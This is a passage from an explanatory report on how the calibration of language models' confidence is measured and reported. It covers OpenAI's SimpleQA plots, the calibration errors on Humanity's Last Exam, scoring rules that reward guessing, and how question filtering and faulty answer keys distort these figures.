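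Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that the ECE changed by 0.149 on average depending on whether they rescaled the probabilities of the valid answer letters to add up to 1. That is more than twice the change OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The tasks and models are different, but small differences between two groups' published calibration errors shouldn't carry much weight.

### Commercial and reasoning models in 2026

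Three papers from 2026 tested newer commercial models, mostly from 2025, using stated confidence. The broadest is by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Across eleven models, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. That average hides large differences between tests and between models. The table gives stated confidence first and accuracy second, in per cent:

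| Test | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 83 / 98 | 95 / 98 | 92 / 97 | 92 / 97 |
| SAT reading | 76 / 98 | 93 / 99 | 83 / 99 | 79 / 93 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 83 / 86 | 99 / 85 | 92 / 84 | 93 / 85 |
| LSAT logic | 82 / 97 | 98 / 97 | 71 / 45 | 86 / 36 |
| HaluEval | 54 / 52 | 60 / 52 | 96 / 52 | 76 / 52 |

In HaluEval, the model rates answers it was given, about half of which are deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings averaged 96%. The average for OpenAI's o3 was close to the share of answers that were correct, but o3 was underconfident on every other test, by 22 points on SAT reading. The SAT and LSAT results are based on only 173 and 86 questions, respectively.

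All four models were underconfident on the two easiest tests, and the large overconfidence appeared where accuracy was low. Psychologists call this pattern the hard–easy effect in people. To isolate it, Michael and colleagues built a test in which a model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then estimates the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. The true probability comes from US government life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For twenty years, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the true probability, but by too little. An overall result such as "overconfident by nine points" therefore depends heavily on how many hard questions a study includes.

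Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern in four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models often gave more than 85% confidence for wrong answers. They looked well calibrated on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, but badly calibrated on graduate-level science and on SimpleQA. If a model gives 95% confidence for nearly every answer, its calibration error shrinks as its accuracy approaches 95%. MMLU is now too easy to reveal this kind of overconfidence, so a developer that reran the GPT-4 test today with stated confidence could report a low calibration error even if only the model's accuracy had improved.

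The models differ more clearly on the harder tests in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by ByteDance researchers. The tests are SimpleQA and BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very difficult mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues measured error with a version of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth curve.

| Model | BeyondAIME error | BeyondAIME accuracy | SimpleQA error | SimpleQA accuracy |
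|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.160 | 68.0% | 0.098 | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.431 | 54.4% | 0.451 | 54.5% |
| Grok 4 | not given | not given | 0.307 | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning on | not given | not given | 0.200 | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | not given | not given | 0.318 | 29.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on SimpleQA and the largest calibration error. The two add up to almost 1, which means it stated near-certainty on almost every question. GPT-5 got fewer answers right, but its stated confidence was far more useful for deciding which answers to check.

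The evidence is mixed on whether more reasoning improves calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a much lower calibration error on SimpleQA with reasoning on, at nearly the same accuracy. But when Mei and colleagues averaged results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on SimpleQA, they found that longer reasoning raised accuracy slightly and calibration error by more. On graduate-level science, where longer reasoning clearly improved accuracy, calibration error fell.

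Wu and colleagues also tested the idea, raised in the online debate over GPT-4, that reinforcement learning could reward honest confidence. Their reward was

$$R = c - (p - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the stated confidence. A model earns the most by answering correctly and reporting its true chance of being right. After training on mathematics, a small Qwen model's error on BeyondAIME fell from 0.632 to 0.177. Rewarding only right answers got it to 0.560. On SimpleQA, which was not part of the training, the error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, still very high for a model that was right about 6% of the time. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to damage calibration, and the reward makes much of the difference.

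### What outsiders can still measure

Outsiders can measure stated confidence and answer frequency on any model they can query, but token probabilities are harder to get. According to Mei and colleagues, the leading closed reasoning models generally don't provide them. Michael and colleagues could not obtain token probabilities from o3 and got none they could use from DeepSeek's models. For GPT-4o, they received probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each step, and they entered zero for any answer letter not among them. They ran the two Llama models themselves from publicly released weights, so this limit did not apply.

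Outside researchers cannot reproduce the GPT-4 plot without token probabilities, because it requires a probability for every lettered option on every question. Estimating these probabilities by repeated sampling works poorly. An option with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples, and three-quarters of the options on such a test are wrong answers, many with probabilities near zero. Chance variation in the counts also spreads out the estimates, making a well-calibrated model's probabilities look more extreme than they are. Correcting for this would take many more samples per question, across thousands of questions.

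Reasoning causes a separate problem even when the probabilities are available. Once a model has written "therefore the answer is C", the probability of C as the next letter is close to 100%, however doubtful the argument was. Michael and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4o and Llama, which they prompted to reason before answering. Karmakar and Chatterjee avoided it by asking for a single token with no reasoning, but few people use models that way.

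The left-hand GPT-4 plot is even harder for outsiders to reproduce, because it describes a base model. To compare calibration before and after post-training, they mostly have to use open-weight models whose developers release both versions, as Meta did with Llama 2.

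## What did SimpleQA show about confidence in 2024?

On 30 October 2024 OpenAI published two calibration plots with SimpleQA, its benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, this time using signals that outsiders can also measure. The plots covered GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini and two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. All four models were overconfident when asked to state their confidence as a percentage. When OpenAI instead asked each question 100 times, how often o1-preview gave an answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct.

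### How OpenAI built and graded the test

OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to browse the web and write questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. One question was "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). While writing each question, the trainer saw replies from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. Wei and colleagues describe this as a rule for every question, but in its launch post OpenAI applies it only to "most" of them. For most of the project, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one version with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier.

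A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites. A third trainer then answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and a ChatGPT grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The grader had misjudged 15 of these, and the trainer had made mistakes on 13. The other 28 came from problems with the questions. For one, reputable websites disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. OpenAI therefore estimated that the benchmark has an error rate of about 3%. At that rate, a model that knew every answer and always stated 100% confidence would look about three points overconfident, much less than the gaps described below.

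ChatGPT also graded the models' replies as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues print the grader's instructions, which use the names of Barack Obama's children as an example. "Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as correct, while a reply that one child may be called James counts as incorrect despite the hedge. A reply counts as not attempted only if it withholds the answer, so doubt expressed alongside an answer doesn't affect the ordinary SimpleQA score.

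These are the results for six of the eight models OpenAI tested, in per cent:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 8.2 |

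On SimpleQA, OpenAI's two small models, o1-mini and GPT-4o mini, gave about equally few correct answers, but o1-mini declined to answer more than a quarter of the questions, while GPT-4o mini declined almost none. OpenAI suggests that reasoning may help a model identify questions it cannot answer correctly. If so, it helped o1-mini only somewhat, because o1-mini still answered 63% of the questions incorrectly.

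### Asking for a percentage

In the first calibration test, the prompt asked the model to fill in two fields, one with its best guess and one with "a confidence score between 0% to 100%". Asking for a guess pushes a model to answer questions it would otherwise decline. OpenAI does not explain how it treated cases where the model still declined, so accuracy in this test may differ from the accuracy in the table above.

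Wei and colleagues sorted the replies by stated confidence into 15 bins of equal width. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, which they call a reassuring sign that the models have some notion of confidence, but it was well below the confidence the models stated. o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

The SimpleQA paper gives no calibration error, no values for the plotted points and no count of replies per bin, so readers have to judge the size of the overconfidence by eye. A newsletter, Signal to Noise, took the plot to mean that a model claiming 50% confidence is wrong about 90% of the time. That is a rough reading, but outside measurements also point to a large error. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA of 0.450 for GPT-4o and 0.750 for GPT-4o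 mini. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If that holds for both models, GPT-4o's stated confidence was 45 percentage points too high on average, and GPT-4o mini's was 75 points too high.

The equal-width bins are also poorly suited to the confidence levels that models tend to state. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of non-reasoning chat models' estimates on the age-at-death test were multiples of 5%. The top bin in OpenAI's plot runs from 93.3% to 100%, so it combines answers given at 95% and 100% confidence, while 90% has a bin to itself. The plot therefore can't show whether answers given at 100% confidence were more reliable than those given at 95%.

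Researchers at Alibaba soon repeated this test on 3,000 questions in Chinese in *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024). They found the same order within each pair of OpenAI models, and every model was overconfident when it stated confidence above 50%. The OpenAI models scored higher than on the English questions (59.3% for GPT-4o and 63.8% for o1-preview), so models can be overconfident outside English trivia and on tests where they get most answers right.

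### Asking 100 times

For the second test, OpenAI asked each question 100 times with the same prompt at a temperature of 1 and measured how often each answer appeared. Thirty bins of equal size hold about 144 questions each, which keeps the standard error of a bin's accuracy to about four percentage points or less.

Accuracy rose with frequency for all four models, and the larger model in each pair was again better calibrated. For o1-preview, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal, but Wei and colleagues again give no figures, so the published result is no more precise than that. The Decoder (2024) described the 100 repetitions as a measure of overconfidence in the models' stated percentages, which confuses the two tests and leaves out o1-preview's good result.

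### Why the two tests can disagree

Suppose a model does not know when a bridge opened. Asked 100 times, it answers 1931 forty times and gives other years the rest of the time, but it adds "90%" to every reply. The frequency test puts its confidence in 1931 at 40%, and the percentage test puts it at 90%. If answers like this are right 40% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated on the first test and 50 points overconfident on the second. The model's uncertainty shows up in the variation between replies, but each reply contains only one year, and post-training may have made the model usually write a high percentage after it.

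*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar split on questions about tables. GPT-4o stated 99.5% confidence on average and was right 76.2% of the time. Measuring GPT-4o mini's confidence by the agreement between its answers across different formats gave an ECE of 0.165, compared with 0.300 for its stated percentages.

Yet Tian and colleagues had found the reverse for GPT-4 in 2023. The difference is probably due in part to the kinds of questions asked. Dates, people and numbers make up 72% of SimpleQA's answers, and a model that doesn't know a date has many plausible options, so its wrong answers vary. On TruthfulQA, one of the question sets in the 2023 tests, a model may repeat the same tempting false answer every time, and answer frequency did worst on that set.

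Some of OpenAI's choices could also have flattered the frequency results:

- **Matching by text.** About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, which a model can write in several ways. The lower frequencies that result move an overconfident model's points towards the diagonal.
- **Scoring the favourite.** If the right answer turns up in 60 of 100 replies and is the most frequent one, the frequency test marks the question correct. A single reply, as in the percentage test, would be right only 60% of the time.
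- **Temperature.** If a model splits 60 to 40 between two one-token answers at a temperature of 1, it splits about 69 to 31 at 0.5. The favourite is no more likely to be true, so the same model now looks more confident.

None of this makes o1-preview's result worthless. It does tie the result to one temperature and one way of counting.

### What choosing difficult questions does

OpenAI's filter makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions. Take a perfectly calibrated model that states 90% on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Now keep only the questions on which at least one of four older models fails. Suppose that happens on 20% of the questions our model gets right and on 90% of those it gets wrong, because models tend to fail on the same things:

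| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 180 |
| Wrong | 100 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 67% |
| Stated confidence | 90% | 90% |

The model has not changed, but it now looks 23 points overconfident. The filter selects questions based on errors, so it favours questions that seem easier than they are. Difficulty alone would not necessarily have this effect, since a calibrated model would state less confidence on questions it could tell were hard.

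Psychologists had this argument about people decades ago. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) gave 80 German students typical general-knowledge questions, which test writers tend to choose because they are difficult or misleading. The students' average confidence was 66.7%, but their accuracy was 52.9%. When the same students compared the populations of randomly drawn German cities, they averaged 70.8% confidence and 71.7% accuracy, so they were no longer overconfident. To check that cities weren't just an easier subject to judge, the researchers selected city questions as difficult as the general-knowledge ones, and the overconfidence returned.

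Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, goes further and shows mathematically that almost any judge will look more overconfident on harder tests, even one who is perfectly calibrated on every question. Such a judge will do worse than expected on some tests by chance, and those tests will then seem both hard and overconfidently answered. This chance effect is negligible over SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, but deliberately keeping questions that models got wrong has a similar effect.

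OpenAI did not publish results for the questions its trainers dropped, so it is unknown how much of the overconfidence on SimpleQA comes from the filter. Chhikara found an ECE of only 0.071 for GPT-4o on the older and easier TriviaQA, against 0.450 on SimpleQA, but the filter is only one of many differences between the two sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did poorly on SimpleQA, although no Claude model was used to choose the questions. This suggests that many of them are obscure. The filter also can't explain why o1-preview did well on one calibration test and badly on the other, since both used the same questions. If anything, o1-preview's answer frequencies might have looked underconfident on an unfiltered set.

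The filter also affects plain accuracy scores. The Decoder corrected its article two days after publication because it had missed how OpenAI chose the questions and had treated the low scores as a measure of the models' general ability.

Newer models' measured calibration still varies widely between question sets. On *MSQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark in the style of SimpleQA, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 34 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 39. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which mixes mathematics, spatial puzzles and deliberately unknowable questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human tester's 0.105. Five of the fifteen models tested did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence.

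### When guessing pays

To rank models by one number, Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. With $c$ correct, $i$ incorrect and $n$ not attempted,

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}.$$

SimpleQA's F-score gives some credit for caution, because a wrong answer adds 2 to the denominator and a declined question adds only 1. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts must answer 19% of all questions correctly to reach an F-score of 30%, while a model that attempts every question must answer 30% correctly.

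The weakness, which Adam Kalai of OpenAI pointed out, is that the F-score still rewards guessing. The paper shows that a guess always pays when the model is more than 50% sure. In fact the bar is lower. If a model guesses on one question it would otherwise decline, with a chance $q$ of being right, its expected score becomes

$$\frac{2c + 2q}{2c + 2i + n + 1},$$

which is higher than before whenever $q$ is greater than $F/2$. Take a model with 30 right, 30 wrong and 40 declined. Its F-score is 60/160, or 37.5%, so any guess with a better than 19% chance pays. If it guesses on ten more questions with a 30% chance on each, it can expect three more right answers and seven more wrong ones, and its score rises to 38.8%.

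Wei and colleagues propose a fix, which is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-p$ for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only when

$$q > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

A model that is 70% confident in its answer should give it if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, because the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. If the penalty is 9 points, the expected score is −2 and the model should decline, since answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90%.

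The penalty changes the ranking considerably. At $p = 1$, o1-preview scores −5.4 per hundred questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet −7.2, Claude 3 Haiku −14.5 and GPT-4o −22.6. Haiku beats GPT-4o despite answering only 5% of the questions correctly, because it declined three-quarters of them. At $p = 9$, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (−296) overtakes o1-preview (−390). All eight models score below zero at both settings, which is worse than declining every question.

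The models weren't told about any penalty before answering, so such a ranking is somewhat unfair. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* later proposed stating the required confidence in the question, such as a 90% target with a penalty of 9. Developers can also train with penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes one method that uses a penalty of 1 and another that trains a separate model for each penalty. But a fixed penalty sets only one confidence threshold. If that threshold is 90%, a model earns the same score for a right answer at 91% confidence as at 99%, so a penalty score can't replace a calibration plot.

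### A developer's plot outside the release documents

SimpleQA's calibration plots are a grade 2 disclosure because OpenAI published them in a benchmark paper and a launch post, not in a release document for any of the four models. The Claude models appear in the accuracy table but not in the calibration plots, so the paper doesn't compare calibration across developers. All four models had been through post-training, so the plots can't show whether that training still harmed calibration as it had for GPT-4.

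In one respect, OpenAI disclosed more than it had in 2023: it released the questions, the confidence prompt and the grader's instructions, so outsiders could rerun the percentage test on any model they could query. OpenAI reported SimpleQA accuracy scores in later system cards.

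## What does the calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam mean?

The calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) mainly measures how far a model's average stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. It is a poor guide to whether the model's confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. When the exam came out in January 2025, leading models had a stated confidence of around 90% but answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, so their calibration errors were above 80%. Later models have lower calibration errors, some because they answer more questions correctly and others because their stated confidence is also lower.

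### Questions that had already defeated the models

Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the exam's questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Mathematics makes up 41% of the 2,500 public questions. About a quarter are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

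Contributors had to test each question on leading models before submitting it. Under the rule given in the *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, and no more than one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with o1-mini and o1-preview added for questions without images. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers then chose the final set.

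SimpleQA's filter was much milder, keeping a question if any of four models answered it wrongly. HLE's rule keeps the filtering models' accuracy close to zero by design, and the organisers attribute their few right answers to chance variation between runs. Such a model's calibration error is therefore roughly its average confidence on questions chosen because it had failed them. This selection exaggerates overconfidence even more than SimpleQA's filter does.

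The filter can't be the whole explanation, though. Grok 2 wasn't used to filter the questions, and its calibration error was 87%, close to GPT-4o's 89%. But models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the filter may have raised Grok 2's error indirectly.

### From a reply to an error figure

Phan and colleagues took their confidence prompt from SimpleQA. The model writes an explanation, then an answer, then its confidence as a percentage, so it rates an answer it has just argued for. OpenAI's o3-mini, acting as the judge, extracts the answer and the percentage from each reply and compares the answer with the answer key.

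If a response gives no confidence percentage, the judge's instructions are to "Put 100 if there is no confidence score available." When a model replies only that it doesn't know, the judge therefore finds no answer, marks the reply wrong and records 100% confidence, the worst possible result for calibration. The same reply with "0%" at the end would count as perfectly calibrated. The effect depends on how often a model omits the percentage, which the fixed format should make fairly rare.

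The organisers then compute the RMS calibration error with code that one of them, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, had released for an earlier image-recognition project.

### The published errors

The exam's paper has gone through several versions. In the first, from January 2025, Phan and colleagues used 3,000 questions and GPT-4o as the judge. They later removed questions with mistakes or easily searchable answers, added some replacements, and settled on 2,500 in April 2025. The revised paper also uses the newer judge. Accuracy comes first in each cell and calibration error second, both in per cent:

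| Model | January 2025 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.3 / 92.5 | 2.7 / 89 |
| Grok 2 | 3.8 / 93.2 | 3.0 / 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 / 88.9 | 4.1 / 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.0 / 93.1 | 4.6 / 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.2 / 93.9 | 6.6 / 82 |
| o1 | 9.1 / 93.4 | 8.0 / 83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only) | 9.4 / 81.8 | 8.5 / 73 |
| o3-mini (text only) | not tested | 13.4 / 80 |

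All seven models that appear in both versions have a lower calibration error in the second, although their accuracy barely changed. o1's error fell by ten points. The questions and the judge both changed between versions, so the two tables don't show which change lowered the error.

The first figure for o1 is also hard to reconcile with its accuracy. Even if o1 had claimed 100% confidence on every question, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy would have been 90.9 points. An RMS error of 93.4 would be possible only if the right answers were concentrated in a few of the bins, which seems unlikely.

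The *Nature* version, published in January 2026, adds three models that came out after the exam. Claude 4 Sonnet had 7.8% accuracy and a 75% calibration error, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 21.6% and 72%, and GPT-5 had 25.3% and 50%. The organisers list them separately because their developers could have seen the public questions.

Adding a model's accuracy to its calibration error gives a rough estimate of its average confidence, provided the model is overconfident by a similar amount throughout. The estimate is 92% for GPT-4o and 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's error was 17 points lower than GPT-4o's, but its average confidence seems to have been about the same, so the whole improvement came from getting more answers right. GPT-5's estimate is 75%, which suggests that it stated lower confidence than the other two.

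In the preprint, Phan and colleagues call confident wrong answers on the exam "indicative of confabulation/hallucination". *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, from September 2025, objects that the metric only tests the probability a model attaches to an answer it has already given. Some users will ignore a low percentage, so it may be better for them if the model withholds the answer. The corresponding passage in the *Nature* version of the exam paper no longer mentions hallucination.

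### Why o3's error fell

In April 2025 OpenAI's new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, had much lower errors on the exam than earlier models. Scale AI's researchers looked into the reason. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, reported average confidence alongside the usual figures. They also computed the error each model would have had if its confidence scores had been random numbers between 0 and 100. All figures are in per cent:

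| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Error | Error with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (text only) | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 |

o3 did about as well as random numbers, and the first three models did far worse. o3's stated percentages were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100, whereas o1 gave high confidence on most replies. Han and colleagues plotted o3's accuracy against its confidence in ten bins and saw no strong relationship. A user who trusted o3's answers at 90% and rejected those at 20% would have gained little. o3's lower calibration error was therefore not evidence that its confidence was higher on questions it could answer.

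The confidence scores from o3 may still reflect a little knowledge of which answers are right. They average 55%, which is further from its accuracy of 20.3% than the 50% average of random scores. For o3 to match the calibration error of random scores despite this, its scores must have been less spread out than random ones, or slightly higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The published figures don't show which.

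Random numbers are also an easy standard to beat. A model with o3's accuracy that wrote "50%" after every answer would have a calibration error of about 30, lower than o3's.

### Too confident on one test and too cautious on another

Han and colleagues tested whether o3 was less confident about everything by running the same procedure on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that all four models almost always solve. A well-calibrated model should be close to certain on nearly every question.

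o3 got 96.7% of the problems right but stated only 84% confidence on average, and its error was 24%. The other three models stated 99% or 100%, with errors of 3% or 4%. On this test o3 was the worst calibrated of the four, after being the best on HLE. The average gap was only about 13 points, but o3 gave some answers less than 50% confidence, and squaring makes those large gaps count heavily.

The researchers saw no pattern in which answers received the low scores. They changed the prompt to ask models to explain their confidence score as well as their answer. o3 never explained its scores, yet the scores below 50% disappeared. Its average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24% to 9%, with accuracy almost unchanged. The new prompt did not affect the other models' calibration errors.

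Scale reported the new prompt's results only for GSM8K. If the low confidence scores had also disappeared on HLE, where o3 got four in five questions wrong, its calibration error there would have risen. Adding a few words to a prompt can therefore lower a model's calibration error on an easy test but might raise it on a hard one.

The second GSM8K table probably contains a misprint. It lists o1 with 93.3% accuracy, 100% average confidence and an error of 4%, but the first two figures imply an error of nearly 7%. Han and colleagues write that the prompt did not affect any model's accuracy, and o1 had scored 96.4% before, so the intended accuracy may have been 96.3%.

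All four models stated lower confidence on HLE, the harder test, than on GSM8K: o3 went from 84% to 55%, o4-mini from 99% to 77%, o1 from 100% to 93% and o3-mini from 100% to 96%. Their confidence moved in the right direction, but their accuracy fell by 76 to 88 points, so even o3's adjustment was much too small. Han and colleagues also note that repeated sampling had given better calibration on SimpleQA, but asking every question 100 times would cost 100 times as much.

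### A gap in the arithmetic

The four errors in Scale's HLE table are all slightly smaller than they should be. If $g_m$ is the average confidence minus the accuracy in bin $m$, then

$$\sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, g_m^2} \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, g_m\Bigr|.$$

The left side is the RMS error and the right side is the difference between average confidence and accuracy over the whole test, so the RMS error can't be smaller than that difference. For o1 the difference is 93 − 8.0 = 85 points, but the published error is 83. The difference and the published error are 82.6 and 80 for o3-mini, 58.9 and 57 for o4-mini, and 34.7 and 34 for o3. Rounding could explain the shortfall for o3 but not for the other three models.

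A public copy of Hendrycks's function in the pytorch-ood software library (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*) suggests a cause. The function sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins of 100, with any remainder going into the last bin. It then adds up the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, but the loop stops one bin early and leaves out the most confident answers. Those answers still count in the total that the sum is divided by, so the code in effect treats them as perfectly calibrated.

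With 2,500 answers, the function would skip one of 25 bins. If the gap is the same in every bin, skipping one multiplies the error by √(24/25), or 0.98, and reduces o1's 85 points to 83.3. The effect would be larger for o3-mini, which took only the text questions. There are about 2,158 of those, so the last bin would hold 158 answers and the error would be 79.5, compared with a published 80.

The fit is good, but pytorch-ood is not the exam's own evaluation script. The library's version credits an older Hendrycks project than the one the exam's paper cites. The skipped bin is therefore a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

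The random scores offer a second check. For a model with accuracy $a$, confidence scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 should give an RMS error of about

$$\sqrt{(0.5-a)^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}}.$$

That comes to 41% for o3, 43% for o4-mini, 47% for o3-mini and 51% for o1. Scale reports 36%, 39%, 42% and 45%, which are four to six points too low. Skipping the last bin would lower the expected values to about 38%, 40%, 41% and 48%, which are closer to Scale's figures but don't match them exactly. The last bin could hold up to 199 answers if some replies were missing, which would explain the rest of the shortfall for o3 and o1.

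None of this makes o3's result look better, because Scale presumably calculated its error and the random one with the same code. The problem matters more when researchers apply the function to a small test. *TCSAlgBench* uses what it calls the "released implementation" on 398 proofs, with a bin size of 40. If that version has the same loop, the published error leaves out the last bin of 78 proofs. These are the most confident fifth of the results, where overconfidence would do the most harm.

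### What wrong answer keys do

As on SimpleQA, errors in the answer key make a model that is confident and correct look overconfident. They also make an underconfident model look less underconfident.

Estimates of how many HLE answers are wrong differ. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Phan and colleagues partially replicated the finding. The *Nature* version reports an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set and about 18% for a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. The second figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which is close to FutureHouse's method. The organisers argue that a lone reviewer can miss something, such as a decades-old paper that settles the answer. Disagreement therefore doesn't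 always mean that an answer is wrong, but the disagreement rate is the best available estimate of the error rate.

The difficulty filter probably made the problem worse. A question with a wrong key passes the filter easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempted questions had wrong keys and all of them passed. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that remained, or 16%. Human reviewers then checked the questions, but according to the first version of the paper, they didn't have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

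Faulty answer keys distort measured calibration more for stronger models. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong and a model is right equally often on those questions as on the others, o1's measured accuracy of 8.0% corresponds to a true accuracy of 9.5%. Faulty keys would then explain only 1.5 points of its 83-point calibration error. A model that scores 54.8% would have a true accuracy of 64.8%, so the keys would add ten points to its apparent overconfidence. A perfect model that always claimed 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 15%. Faulty keys mattered little when the exam came out, but they now account for a good part of the calibration error measured for the strongest models.

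*HLE-Verified* (2026), a checked and corrected edition of the exam, likewise treats the flaws as biasing both calibration and accuracy. The organisers maintain their own corrected edition, HLE-Rolling. In the version of 17 September 2026, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Harder questions raise the calibration error of a model that keeps stating the same confidence, which is the opposite of the corrections' effect. Calibration errors from the two editions are therefore not comparable.

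### The error in 2026

A Wikipedia table dated 1 May 2026 lists results from the leaderboard that Phan and colleagues run with Scale. The last column below shows the approximate error each model would have if it claimed 100% confidence on every question, which is 100 minus its accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Error (%) | Error if always certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
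| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 95 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy of the six models and a much lower calibration error than Mistral Medium 3. But its error was only three points below that of an always-certain model with the same accuracy, while Mistral's was 18 points below. By this comparison, Gemini was more overconfident than Mistral, and its error was lower because it answered more questions correctly. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were less overconfident than Gemini, at 18 and 17 points below.

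By late 2026, the top entry on Phan and colleagues' leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and a 39% calibration error. The second entry had 46.5% accuracy and a 20% calibration error, the lowest of any entry. Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy as the second entry, but its calibration error was 31 points higher, so that difference has to come from the confidence the models stated.

Even so, an error of 20% is less impressive than it would have been in 2025. A model with 46.5% accuracy would have an error of about 3.5% if it stated 50% confidence in every answer. The leaderboard doesn't publish average confidence, a random baseline or AUROC. It gives margins of error for accuracy but not for calibration.

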